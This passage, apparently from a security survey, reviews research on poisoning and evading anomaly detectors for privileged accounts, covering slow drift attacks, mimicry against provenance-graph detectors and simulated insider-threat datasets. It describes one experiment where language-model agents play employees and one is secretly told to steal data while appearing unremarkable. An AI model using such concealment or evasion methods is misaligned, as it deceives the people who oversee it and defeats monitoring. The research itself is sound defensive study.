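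ANTIDOTE finds the directions in which traffic has the largest median absolute deviation (MAD), measuring traffic from a multidimensional median rather than from the mean. It also sets the alert threshold from the median and MAD of the residuals. The usual threshold assumes that residuals follow a bell curve, but large residuals were more common on the Abilene network than they would be under a bell curve.

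For any amount of chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector. It still gave a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms with 10% chaff. The original did little better than guessing with 20% chaff. On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed only slightly worse than the original.

ANTIDOTE also resisted the slow attack, though how well depended on how fast the attack grew. According to Nelson, attacks that grew by 5% or 15% a week were most effective after a few weeks and then weakened, because ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the chaff. Attacks that grew by 1% or 2% a week kept becoming more effective for longer before they levelled off.

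However, these attacks were not designed to beat ANTIDOTE. The best-informed attacker optimised its chaff against ordinary PCA, and this chaff was the least effective kind against ANTIDOTE. Random chaff, which requires no knowledge of the network, remained as effective as before. An adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the medians might therefore be more effective than those tested.

Medians also fail once the attacker supplies more than half of the data. That is unlikely on Abilene, where many people share each link, but an intruder who controls six of the last ten runs of a nightly job can set the median of a ten-day window.

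### Why cleaning misses ordinary-looking records

Both versions of the traffic detector already cleaned their training data by discarding whatever the previous week's model had flagged. The original detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff in the slower attacks. It discarded more of the fastest-growing chaff at first, but the rate fell to the same level within about a month because the detector had learned from the chaff it missed.

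This kind of cleaning removes outliers, records that lie far from the rest, but a slow attacker never produces one. Suppose an account reads 100 customer records a day and an insider increases this by 5% a week. After a year the account reads about 1,260 a day. A filter that discards any day more than 30% above the previous week's average would not have discarded any of those days. A limit of 4% would catch the increase, but it would also discard many ordinary busy days.

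The total change over the year reveals the attack, but the filter misses it because it compares each day only with the week before. A defender could instead compare the current detector with a trusted older copy. A copy from the start of the year would flag 1,260 records a day immediately. The copy has to predate the attacker, unlike the previous week's model in the Abilene experiments, which the attacker had already poisoned. Even a clean copy will flag an administrator whose workload has grown for good reasons.

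Another option is to limit how fast the baseline can move. If it can rise by no more than 1% a week, an attacker needs about 231 weeks, or nearly four and a half years, to make a tenfold increase look normal. But an honest administrator whose work doubles will set off alerts for about 70 weeks unless someone resets the baseline by hand.

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues (2011) tested slow poisoning against three defences in a different setting, network coordinate systems. These systems give each computer a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two computers predicts the delay between them. Each computer keeps adjusting its position according to what others report. One existing defence rejected reports that were statistical outliers. On PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research machines, Chan-Tin and colleagues made 5% of the computers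 send false information with small, consistent errors.

Without attackers, the median error in the predicted delays was 11%. The attackers' false data raised it to 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours. Chan-Tin and colleagues estimate that these times correspond to only two and ten contacts with each malicious computer. In earlier attacks that used random false data, the median error peaked at 22%, even with more than 10% of the computers malicious and no defence. The slow attack therefore did more damage than the random one, and did it just as quickly.

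A second defence added trusted computers that communicated only with each other, so the attackers couldn't influence them. The attackers still split the rest of the network into two groups that appeared to be far apart, while barely increasing the median error. They did the same to a network protected by a reputation system, in which other computers had to vouch for each reported position. These computers tolerated small errors because real delays vary, and the errors added up. A manager who approves each slight extension of an administrator's access might make the same mistake.

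Outlier removal has a further weakness if the detector judges records by their closest neighbours. Two of the detectors that Bhargava analysed, DBSCAN and LOF, work this way. Harmless records elsewhere in the data don't offset planted ones as they do when the detector uses a mean, so a modest number of planted records could make an attack look ordinary even if the peer group is large.

### Judging records by their effect or their order

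A defender can screen training data by measuring how each record affects the model, rather than by checking whether the record looks strange. Nelson tested this idea on SpamBayes, an email spam filter. The method, called Reject On Negative Impact, discards a message if adding it to the training data makes the filter less accurate on a set of test messages.

One attack used messages full of dictionary words to make the SpamBayes filter classify ordinary email as spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. A new method for cleaning the training data found and removed all of the attack messages, but it also discarded about 3% of training messages when there was no attack.

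The method was much less effective against an attacker who wanted SpamBayes to block one particular future email. Most of those attacks still succeeded, presumably because the test messages didn't include the target. A spam filter learns from messages already labelled as spam or legitimate, and an anomaly detector usually lacks such labels. Anomaly detectors are still likely to have the same problem, because someone preparing a single theft from one database can poison the detector while leaving its general accuracy almost unchanged.

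The order of the records may also contain evidence of poisoning. Wang (2020), in a dissertation at Louisiana Tech University, applied the frog-boiling idea to systems that recognise people by their typing rhythm. These systems keep learning because typing varies more than a fingerprint. The attack fed them samples that moved slowly from the real user's rhythm towards an impostor's, with random variation to help each one pass as genuine.

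Wang's defence looks for correlation between successive training samples. An honest typist's samples should mostly scatter around a usual rhythm, whereas each poisoned sample continues from the one before. This signal is promising for typing because a person's rhythm depends fairly little on the text. Administrators' sessions depend heavily on the task, so a correlation test might flag a three-week database project as readily as an attack.

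### One false sensor in a water plant

Experiments on industrial control systems resemble the case of a single-user account more closely, because the attacker produces all the data from one source. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studies an attacker who has taken over one sensor and can make it report anything. In one example, the sensor reports that a full water tank is nearly empty, so the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows.

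They used records from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, which logs 51 readings every second. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data. It monitored a few related readings, such as a tank's level and the state of its pumps, and raised an alert if the rebuilt values stayed too far from the real ones.

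The attacker first sent batches of false readings that moved gradually towards those it ultimately wanted the detector to accept. If a batch raised no alert, the detector retrained on it together with some older data. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its internal settings and when it would retrain. Kravchik and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the batches. One took the largest steps that the detector would accept, and the other calculated smaller steps from the detector's gradients, which show how its errors respond to changes in the data.

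They tried to prepare the detector for seven attacks from the SWaT collection and gave up on an attack after 300 attempts. The table shows how the results varied with the number of consecutive readings the detector examined together.

| Readings examined together | Successes with large steps (of 7) | Batches needed with large steps | Successes with gradients (of 7) | Batches needed with gradients |
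|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 to 31 | 5 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 to 35 | 5 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 to 39 | 4 | 9 to 11 |

Kravchik and colleagues had already lowered the alert threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 for three of the seven attacks. At 0.2, two of those three attacks needed only one or two batches, regardless of sequence length.

Longer sequences make poisoning harder because each false reading has to fit with more of its neighbours. They reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alerts that are real, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40. Lowering the threshold also made poisoning harder, and on the SWaT data it could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Such a tight threshold is unlikely to be practical for privileged accounts,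 because people's work varies much more than a water plant's routine.

Running two detectors side by side looked even better in a small test on artificial signals. To make one moderately large attack look normal, the attacker needed 8 batches against a detector that examined 2 readings together and 5 against one that examined 22. When either detector could raise the alert, the attacker needed 62 batches. A defender of privileged accounts could similarly run one model on individual commands and another on whole weeks of activity, but would need to test whether the gain is the same.

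The detector's design also limited the attack. Normal readings lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network's last layer could only produce values between −1 and 1, so no amount of poisoning could train it to reconstruct a reading far outside that range. Within the range, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept anything. A preset ceiling on the number of customer records an account reads in a day would limit an attack in a similar way.

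Kravchik and colleagues think their results show some natural robustness to poisoning, because the attacker often needed more poisoned data than the detector had originally trained on. A long preparation gives operators time to notice the attack, and ordinary changes in the plant can undo the attacker's progress. They tested their attacks only on autoencoders but expect them to work on other neural networks, including recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward.

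### Detectors that retrain continually

Newer detectors can retrain much more often than once a week. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that updates every 15 minutes. It learns from provenance graphs, which record how the processes, files and network connections on a computer act on each other. These records are closer to privileged activity than traffic or water levels are, and one of the staged attacks in the test data involved taking full administrative control of a machine. The six datasets, each covering six to ten days, came from exercises that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in 2018 and 2019, in which teams attacked computers that were also doing ordinary work.

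A model that keeps learning tends to forget older behaviour and flag it when it returns. METANOIA therefore keeps a pool of unusual but apparently harmless examples and replays them during training. An attacker could exploit this, because a malicious example in the pool would repeatedly train the detector to treat malicious behaviour as normal. Ying and colleagues point out that screening the pool is paradoxical, because a system that could reliably tell which examples were malicious would need no further detection.

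To solve this, METANOIA marks some activity as suspicious, passes the mark through the graph as processes interact with other parts of the system, and keeps anything with a mark out of the pool. Unlike outlier removal, this depends on where activity came from as well as on how unusual it looks.

The rule worked well when the logs were complete. In five of the six datasets, no process involved in an attack entered the pool. In the sixth, from Android devices, the logs lacked the events that show one process starting another, so the marks couldn't spread. Twelve attack processes entered a pool of 1,504, and METANOIA missed one of the three time windows that contained an attack. The marks also reduced false alarms. On average, 43% of the windows that METANOIA flagged contained an attack, compared with 10% without the marks and 1.8% with continual learning alone.

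Ying and colleagues say that replay makes METANOIA more sensitive to poisoning. They tested poisoning directly with a method from other researchers, who had added a day of attack data to the training set and checked whether their detector still caught that attack. Ying and colleagues report good results but give no figures. Even with figures, the test would be weak evidence about slow drift, because a recorded attack doesn't adapt to the detector. An intruder who knew how METANOIA spreads suspicion could try to work through processes that it never marks. An intruder who signs in with a stolen administrator password might already start from such a process.

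Some organisations may prefer to retrain only when a separate drift detector finds that behaviour has changed. An attacker could then target the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examine such attacks on detectors that track how malware evolves, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They note that drift detectors differ from malware classifiers in purpose and technique, so an attack that succeeds against a classifier may not work against a drift detector.

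### From measurements to administrator sessions

These remedies also work less well for privileged accounts because each account produces few records. Three weeks of traffic on one Abilene flow gave the detector 6,048 measurements. An administrator with 20 sessions a day would need 302 working days to produce as many. With so little data, a median or a MAD fluctuates from week to week even without an attacker, so the defender has to accept a looser threshold. Looser thresholds made poisoning easier in the water plant.

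Frequent retraining probably helps the attacker here, as it does with simpler detectors. In the simulated Abilene traffic, the attack took three weeks to reach a 50% miss rate because the detector retrained weekly. If a similar detector retrained every night, an attacker might need only a few nights, provided each night added enough new data to shift the detector.

The laboratory attackers also had unusual freedom over their data. They could send network traffic that did nothing useful, or make a hijacked sensor report a false water level. An intruder on a privileged account has to perform every action that the log shows, and other controls may detect those actions. This restricts the intruder only slightly if the account can repeat harmless queries all day.

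Traffic, typing rhythms and water levels can all change in very small steps, but many features of an administrator's session can't. An intruder can read 5% more records than last week, but signing in to a new server or granting a permission either happens or it doesn't. Slow drift is therefore most relevant to features such as volumes, rates and working hours.

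## Laboratory experiments on imitating normal behaviour

An intruder who can't wait for a detector to retrain may try to evade the current version by making the attack look like ordinary activity. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested such mimicry on detectors that monitor which programs run on a computer, which files they open and where they send data. An administrator's commands leave traces in this activity too. But these detectors model programs and files rather than accounts, and most of the attacks in the test data began with malicious software or a flaw in a program, not with a stolen password.

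### Padding a sequence of system calls

A program makes a system call to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data. One of the first detectors to monitor these calls, by Forrest and colleagues, recorded the short sequences of calls, for example six in a row, that a program made in normal use. It raised an alert when the program made a sequence that it had not recorded.

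In 2002, Wagner and Soto introduced the mimicry attack against detectors that monitor a program's system calls. As Goyal, Han and colleagues explain in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), an attacker could add calls that did nothing useful until every sequence matched one the detector had learned. Suppose a detector looks at two calls at a time, and a program normally opens a file, reads it, writes to it and closes it. The detector learns the pairs open–read, read–write and write–close. An attack that opens a file and immediately writes to it produces open–write, a pair the detector hasn't learned. If the attacker inserts a read and ignores the result, the detector has learned every pair, but the attack still alters the file.

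The attacker can't leave out the opening or writing steps without the attack failing. Mimicry therefore works only if a sequence of harmless-looking actions can connect the steps the attack needs. Other researchers repeatedly found such sequences, and according to Goyal and colleagues, these findings cast doubt on a whole generation of anomaly detectors.

Software that learns the usual order of entries in an administrator's log may share this weakness. Harmless commands that the intruder runs first can mislead a model that evaluates each entry using the ones before it. But the intruder has fewer ways to disguise the attack, because a security log contains fewer and larger events than a list of system calls. If the attack requires giving someone administrator rights, that entry appears regardless of the entries around it, and a fixed rule can look for it. This is an inference from the system-call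 result, since Goyal and colleagues and the later studies attacked graph-based detectors.

### What a provenance graph adds

Many later detectors, like METANOIA, learn from provenance graphs instead. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* compares such graphs to detailed maps of how information flows through a computer. The table lists the four links, usually called edges, in the graph produced when an administrator starts a backup by hand.

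| Source | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's command shell | starts | Backup program |
| Backup program | reads | Customer database |
| Backup program | writes | Archive file |
| Backup program | sends data to | Backup server |

Suppose an intruder uses the same shell to start an unfamiliar program, which reads the customer database and sends data to an outside address. A list of file accesses would show only that two programs read the database that day. The graph also shows what started each program and where each sent data afterwards.

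This should make mimicry harder because, although an intruder can still add harmless actions, the graph connects them to the program that performed them and, through that program, to the original break-in. In principle, a detector could trace those connections back and treat everything that descends from the break-in as suspicious.

A busy computer produces millions of edges, so detectors cut the graph into small pieces and summarise them. Unicorn, one of the detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested, looks no more than three steps away from each program, file or connection. If an intruder's program reads an ordinary settings file four steps from the break-in, the full graph still links that action to the break-in, but Unicorn's summary of the piece around it looks the same as if a legitimate program had read the file.

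### Diluting the attack

Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors: StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and an autoencoder that examines the whole graph. Their simulated attacker could read the computer's audit logs to learn what normal activity looked like, but could not alter the logs or remove any part of the attack. It could only add actions, and only through programs it already controlled.

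These additions worked because most of the detectors judged a large amount of activity at once. Suppose the graph of an attack contains 1,000 pieces, of which 100 are unusual. To a detector like Unicorn, which compares the proportions of different pieces with those in normal graphs, 10% of this graph looks wrong. If the attacker adds 9,000 harmless pieces in their usual proportions, the same 100 unusual pieces make up only 1% of the graph.

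StreamSpot has a similar weakness. It turns each piece of the graph into a list of 1,000 values, each plus one or minus one, then adds the lists together and keeps only the sign of each total as its summary of the graph. If 60 pieces of an attack have plus one in a given position and 40 have minus one, the sign there is plus. If the attacker adds 100 harmless pieces, 70 of which have minus one in that position, there are 90 plus ones and 110 minus ones, and the sign becomes minus. With enough harmless pieces, the summary of the attack comes to resemble a summary of normal activity.

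ProvDetector avoids this kind of averaging by examining only the 20 rarest paths through the graph. But harmless activity can also be rare, so an attacker can add paths that are rarer than the attack but resemble activity in the detector's training data. If the attacker adds enough of these paths, they fill all 20 places and the detector never examines the attack.

In tests on more than 100 recorded attacks, Goyal and colleagues evaded all five detectors every time. They also report that their approach worked in live demonstrations and against several detectors used together. The approach depended on knowing how the detectors summarise a graph. A general-purpose method that searched for evasions by trial and error ran for seven days without finding one against StreamSpot, the simplest of the five.

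The 100% success rate is based on only two different attacks. One hundred of the recordings show the same attack, in which a malicious web page exploits the browser and gives the attacker full control of the machine. The other test used a single intrusion from one of DARPA's exercises. For the tests on the hundred recordings, the detectors had learned normal behaviour only from visits to CNN's website. Goyal and colleagues say this favoured the detectors, because such uniform activity allows a tight boundary around what is normal.

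The attacker also had to add a lot of activity. Attacks in the repeated recordings averaged about 28,000 edges each, and the tests added as many as about 100,000 more against Unicorn and 12,000 against ProvDetector. A simple limit on total activity might catch the larger additions, but a count of an administrator's commands might miss them because a single command can make a program open thousands of files.

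### Newer detectors against the same attack

Many newer detectors score each program, file or connection separately, or each interaction between two of them. They don't rely on a summary of the whole graph that harmless activity could dilute, so adding a harmless file access in one place has little effect on the score of a suspicious connection elsewhere. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors in a common framework called Velox, which is also the name of the paper's own detector. According to *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the comparison found that Goyal and colleagues' attack had little effect on detectors of this kind.

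A detector that is unaffected by one attack can still perform poorly. Bilot and colleagues identified nine shortcomings in the eight systems and judged them unfit for practical use, despite earlier reports of near-perfect detection. Yang and colleagues found that Velox detected only 9 of 68 malicious items in a DARPA recording called CADETS, though it raised just one false alarm.

Yang and colleagues' own detector, ProvFusion, gives each item three scores, based on its description (such as a file path), its pattern of connections and how plausible its interactions are. Seven small detectors combine these scores differently, and ProvFusion raises an alert when at least four agree. Yang and colleagues then repeated the 2023 attack with the original code, and the table shows the results. The counts match the CADETS recording, so the table's first row gives ProvFusion's published result on that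 recording without an attack.

| Edges added | Malicious items found (of 68) | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 | 43% |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 | 39% |

Yang and colleagues write that the attack hid nothing, but in their figures the detector found two fewer malicious items at the highest setting. The change in false alarms was much larger. They think the detector reacted to the added edges, which looked out of place in their immediate surroundings. If so, an analyst who investigated one of these alarms might find the intruder, and the camouflage would have backfired. If the alarms instead flagged innocent programs and files, the attack would mainly have wasted the analyst's time. The published counts don't distinguish between these cases.

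*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea that intruders can look more suspicious when they imitate harmless behaviour from the wrong program. Its detector learns how each named program, file or network port usually behaves. If a program called nginx, which normally runs a web server, starts searching through files, the detector raises an alert, even though the same behaviour is normal for the search tool find.

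The method resembles the mean-and-radius detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, except that each name has its own mean and radius. In the best-performing version, each radius covers at least 98% of the harmless examples with that name. An item triggers an alert if it lies outside the radius for its name or closer to the mean for a different name. ProvAgent learns these values from harmless logs collected under controlled conditions, so an intruder can't shift them gradually unless the defender later retrains on live data.

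Yan and colleagues also reused the 2023 code on CADETS and report that ProvAgent's performance stayed stable. However, it was not very accurate even without an attack. It found 19 malicious items, missed 53 and raised 1,941 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts were real. AI agents then investigate the alerts and look for related evidence. On unaltered CADETS data, they increased the number of known signs of attack found from 7 of 22 to 16. This makes the first stage more useful, but it doesn't show that the agents would do as well against an intruder who had planted misleading activity.

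### Training on altered graphs

Training can also make a detector less sensitive to the kinds of change an attacker might make. *MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on pairs of altered copies of the same graph. The alterations add or remove links and items, or replace an item's features with those of another item of the same type. They must also be possible on a real system. For example, a file can't connect directly to a network address, because only a program can send its contents. The model learns to describe both copies in the same way while keeping unrelated graphs apart, so small changes have less effect on its results.

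The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, when the attacker manipulated 50% of the relevant parts of the graph. The results match the CADETS data.

| Manipulation | ThreaTrace | MAGIC | FLASH | MirGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Links added between malicious and harmless items | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Features of malicious items disguised | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
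| Both | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

MirGuard clearly did better than the other three detectors in this comparison. It also still scored 0.90 and 0.95 in two tests that disturbed half of the training data instead. But the test attacks closely resembled the changes it was trained on. Its training graphs had up to half of their links, items or features changed, and the tests changed links and features at the same rate. Sang and colleagues based their attacks on earlier studies and did not design one to exploit MirGuard's weaknesses. An attacker who knew which changes the model had learned to ignore might try to hide the attack among them.

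The high scores also depend on what counts as malicious. Sang and colleagues used CADETS labels that mark 12,846 items as abnormal, while Yan and colleagues used labels that mark only about 70. Sang and colleagues report that 94% of MAGIC's alerts on CADETS were real, but in Yan and colleagues' test only 63 of its 79,829 alerts were real, or less than 0.1%. The different labels probably explain much of this gap, though the studies may also have prepared the data differently. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of detectors that monitor individual computers, that reported benchmark accuracy overstates how well detectors work in more realistic tests.

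### An attack designed for the newer detectors

The 2023 attack exploited summaries of large graphs, so its failure against detectors that don't use such summaries is unsurprising. An adaptive attack would be a better test, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that designing one for fine-grained detectors is a necessary next step.

Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, ran such a test on four detectors that assess individual items: FLASH, MAGIC, NodLink and ThreaTrace. These detectors assess a program or file partly by what surrounds it in the graph, so Nasr and colleagues altered those surroundings to make malicious items look expected. They kept the original attack and added only interactions that matched those in historical logs. In the main tests, the attacker knew how the detector worked and could test each change on a copy of it.

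Recall, the share of malicious items that a detector finds, fell by an average of 59 percentage points to about 21%. The table gives average recall before and after the attack for two sets of DARPA recordings: E3, which includes CADETS, and OpTC, which covers a larger business network.

| Detector | E3 recall, before → after | OpTC recall, before → after | Harmless OpTC items flagged after the attack |
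|---|---|---|---|
| FLASH | 93% → 7% | 29% → 18% | less than 1% |
| NodLink | 83% → 11% | 66% → 3% | 4% |
| ThreaTrace | 98% → 12% | 78% → 72% | 63% |
| MAGIC | 99% → 2% | 75% → 61% | 44% |

ThreaTrace, MAGIC and FLASH resisted the attack much better on OpTC, but their false alarms or missed detections make this less impressive. Nasr and colleagues suggest that OpTC gave the attacker fewer suitable patterns to imitate and the detectors more descriptive information. The last column shows that ThreaTrace still flagged most malicious items because it flagged most items of any kind, and that MAGIC flagged almost half of the harmless items. FLASH raised few false alarms but had already missed 71% of the malicious items before the attack. NodLink had the best balance between detection and false alarms before the attack, but lost nearly all of its recall.

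Knowing the detector helped the attacker considerably. When the attacker didn't know which detector was in use and couldn't test against it, recall fell by 38 points on average across the published results (the paper's text gives 41). The outcome was also much less predictable. On one E3 recording, FLASH went from finding nearly every malicious item to finding none, while on CADETS it still found them all. A thief with stolen credentials usually starts without knowing the detector, and so can't easily predict whether an attack will go undetected.

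Nasr and colleagues also tested two versions of the 2023 approach. The first followed code that FLASH's developers had published to test robustness. It added links around malicious items but didn't update the descriptions that FLASH and similar detectors derive from those links. Average recall rose by 13 points to 85%, meaning the attack made malicious items easier to find. The second version also updated the descriptions, as real activity would, and recall fell to 43%. Nasr and colleagues' own attack reduced recall to 8% with knowledge of the detector and 33% without it.

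Some of the apparent resistance to the 2023 attack may therefore come from the way researchers simulated it. A real intruder's actions would change every part of the log that depends on them, but a test that changes only some parts can create contradictions that make detection easier. A simulation can also make detection harder if it adds links that no real program could produce. Replaying the altered attack on a working computer would avoid both problems.

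Nasr and colleagues did not attack Velox, ProvFusion, ProvAgent or MirGuard. ProvAgent might be harder to evade, because an intruder would have to imitate a particular program rather than programs in general. MirGuard might tolerate more manipulation. But three of the four detectors that lost most of their recall on E3 are the ones Sang and colleagues used for comparison, and they had also looked excellent before anyone designed an attack for them.

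Adaptive attacks don't always succeed either. On one artificial dataset, which has meaningless numbers in place of file and program names, Nasr and colleagues' method increased NodLink's recall from 59% to 97%. They also tried to recreate ProvNinja, a 2023 attack that replaces rare events with common sequences, and found that it didn't reduce recall. The published code was incomplete, so they rebuilt part of it from the description, and the result may reflect their version more than the original.

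### When the intruder is an administrator

Goyal and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the audit logs, and Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker can either read them or infer much of their contents. An ordinary intruder might first have to gain extra rights or infer the contents by watching other programs. Many privileged accounts already have access to the logs, so the assumption is more realistic for them than for most stolen accounts.

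The assumption that nobody alters the logs is less safe. Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on provenance-based detectors, and 28 of them either assume the recorded evidence is reliable or exclude tampering. None explains which conclusions would still hold if an attacker deleted, delayed or forged records. An administrator who controls the logging system may be able to do all three, and would then not need to imitate normal behaviour.

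An intruder with privileged access may also need to do little to disguise their activity. Heinzl and Nissl note that attackers often use legitimate tools such as PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, and that the resulting graphs closely resemble those of ordinary administration. According to Yan and colleagues, detectors that rely only on patterns of interaction have difficulty distinguishing administrators from attackers, and so raise many false alarms.

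ProvFusion examines only one computer at a time, so it could miss an intruder who uses a stolen administrator password to do something unremarkable on each of fifty servers. It also discards the order and timing of interactions between the same two items, so according to Yang and colleagues it may underestimate attacks that look unusual only as a sequence, such as slow data theft mixed in with legitimate access.

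Tying behaviour to an identity seems the most promising of these ideas for service accounts. A backup account that runs one program, reads one database and contacts one server has a narrow range of normal behaviour, so behaviour copied from elsewhere would stand out. A human administrator's command shell may legitimately start almost any program, so a detector has to allow it a much wider range, which an intruder at that shell can also use.

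## Simulated attacks on employee and cloud accounts

Companies rarely publish records of what their employees and administrators do, so researchers who study account monitoring often write a program that generates months of activity for an imaginary company. They add some attacks and test whether a detector finds them. These records resemble a privileged account's log more closely than network traffic or a provenance graph does, because each record belongs to an account. But the program's designer chooses how regular honest people's behaviour is and how far attackers depart from it, and those choices partly determine how well a detector will do.

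### The CERT dataset

The best-known data on a simulated company comes from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), CERT keeps a database of more than 1,000 real insider cases and has generated several synthetic datasets from scenarios of betrayal and impersonation. The datasets contain logs of logins, emails, website visits, and file and thumb drive use, along with a personality score for each employee.

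The releases differ greatly in how rare the attackers are. Release 4.2 has 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, while release 6.2 has 4,000 employees and only five malicious ones. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities by hand into release 4.2, or about one in every 4,500. (*MambaITD* (2025) counts 7,323.)

CERT remains a standard test for new detectors, but it is dated. Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, notes that it predates workplace tools such as Slack and GitHub, and that existing detectors do substantially worse on ChimeraLog, a newer dataset generated with language models. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) mistakenly calls CERT a real enterprise dataset. Some researchers also make the task easier by choosing which employees to include. Le (2021), in *A Machine Learning Based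 Framework for User-Centered Insider Threat Detection*, criticises such tests, one of which used only 18 of the 4,000 employees in CERT release 6.2.

A bigger problem for privileged accounts is that the logs don't include commands run on servers, changes to permissions or withdrawals from a password vault. A detector trained on them learns how office workers use email and files. Only a few of the attackers are administrators.

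### Isolation forests and contaminated training data

Le and Zincir-Heywood's *Exploring Adversarial Properties of Insider Threat Detection* (2020) examined how such detectors perform in hostile conditions. Their related 2021 journal article, *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats Using Unsupervised Ensembles*, reports a poisoning test in detail. They turned each employee's day in release 4.2 into a row of 500 numbers, such as how many files the employee opened after hours. They trained four detectors on data from 200 employees without labelling the malicious days. The detectors were an autoencoder, LOF (which looks for records in sparse neighbourhoods), LODA (which combines many simple histograms) and an isolation forest.

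An isolation forest finds unusual records by measuring how easily they can be separated from the others. Each of its trees takes a random sample of records and splits it at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, then keeps splitting in the same way until every record is alone. Suppose five sessions read 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100 customer records. The first split falls somewhere between 10 and 100, so it has an 87 in 90 chance, or about 97%, of separating the session with 100 from the other four. The session with 12 needs at least two splits, one on each side. The forest averages the number of splits over all its trees (200 in this study), and a low average marks a record as unusual.

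To test poisoning, Le and Zincir-Heywood varied the number of malicious employees among the 200 from 0 to 70. The isolation forest and LODA were little affected, and the isolation forest improved slightly. The autoencoder and LOF got worse as the number rose, although the autoencoder was still the most accurate of the four with up to 30 malicious employees.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the experiment measures resistance to accidental contamination. The 70 insiders are 35% of the training group, but the attacker's share of the data, ν, was much smaller because CERT's insiders behave normally on most days. Release 4.2 has 966 malicious user-days out of about 330,000, and most of the malicious activity comes in the second half, after the training period. If the 70 insiders were about as active as everyone else, malicious days made up less than 1.5% of the training data.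 Nobody chose those days to shift the detector, as Kloft and Laskov's attacker would. Le and Zincir-Heywood leave informed attackers to future work.

A detector can resist poisoning and still miss most malicious activity. If analysts could examine 1% of user-days, or about seven a day, the forest would find less than 4% of the malicious ones. The autoencoder found up to 12%, and choosing days at random would find 1%. The results are better when counted by insider instead of by day. At the same 1% budget, the autoencoder flagged at least one malicious day for 77% of the insiders.

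One of the five insiders in release 6.2 is an IT administrator who installs software on a supervisor's computer to record keystrokes. The autoencoder found this person with almost no false alarms. To catch another insider, who uploaded documents to Dropbox, it would have had to flag 8.4% of harmless weeks and put more than 1,000 employees under suspicion. The administrator was easy to find because the attack was unlike ordinary work. A privileged account used to copy data it reads every day would probably be harder to detect, as in the Dropbox case.

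### Insiders who try to look ordinary

CERT's insiders follow a script and don't adapt to a detector. Researchers can simulate more careful insiders by altering the records of their activity. *Hybrid Deep Learning Model using SPCAGAN Augmentation for Insider Threat Analysis* (2022) describes testing classifiers on malicious records altered to cause wrong predictions. However, the altered records may describe a day's activity that nobody could have carried out.

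Ferrel simulated the insider's decisions instead. A language model played each of 100 employees, who read one another's messages and posted their own. In some runs, one employee had secret instructions to steal data. In others, that employee also had instructions to be cautious and unremarkable. Ferrel recorded which colleagues each employee suspected and where a simulated behaviour-analytics system ranked the insider.

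The extra caution had no detectable effect on the insider's rank, which moved by less than five places out of 100 on average, but it had a large effect on colleagues' suspicions. Nobody suspected the median cautious insider, while two colleagues suspected the median innocent employee. Ferrel had predicted the opposite in writing before running the simulation.

The unchanged rank shows that caution neither helped nor hurt the insider, but it isn't a detection rate. Ferrel also excluded malicious administrators, and messages in the simulated company were spread far more evenly among employees than in real email from the energy company Enron. Ferrel therefore makes no claim about real workplaces. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of controls that depend on a colleague's judgement, such as a vault that requires a co-worker's approval for each credential.

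### A risk score for Amazon cloud accounts

Cloud providers log almost every administrative request, so their logs are a natural place to look for misused privileges. In *Graph Neural Network–Based Adaptive Threat Detection for Cloud Identity and Access Management*, Madireddy (2025) generated 30 days of such logs for 500 users. The paper's detector found 91% of malicious events with a false positive rate of 4%. The simulated attacks included misuse of a service account, but Madireddy doesn't describe any attempt to evade the detector.

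Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) tested evasion directly in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. Their system evaluates each request to Amazon Web Services throughout a session, not just at login. It uses eight features, each scaled to a value between 0 and 1 and multiplied by a weight.

| Feature | Weight | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
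| Reputation of the network address | 0.22 | Known malicious or anonymous addresses, unfamiliar countries |
| Login time | 0.18 | Access outside the user's usual hours |
| Request rate | 0.17 | More than two standard deviations above the user's baseline |
| Trust in the device | 0.14 | An unregistered device |
| Failed logins | 0.12 | More than five in ten minutes |
| Session length | 0.08 | Much longer than usual |
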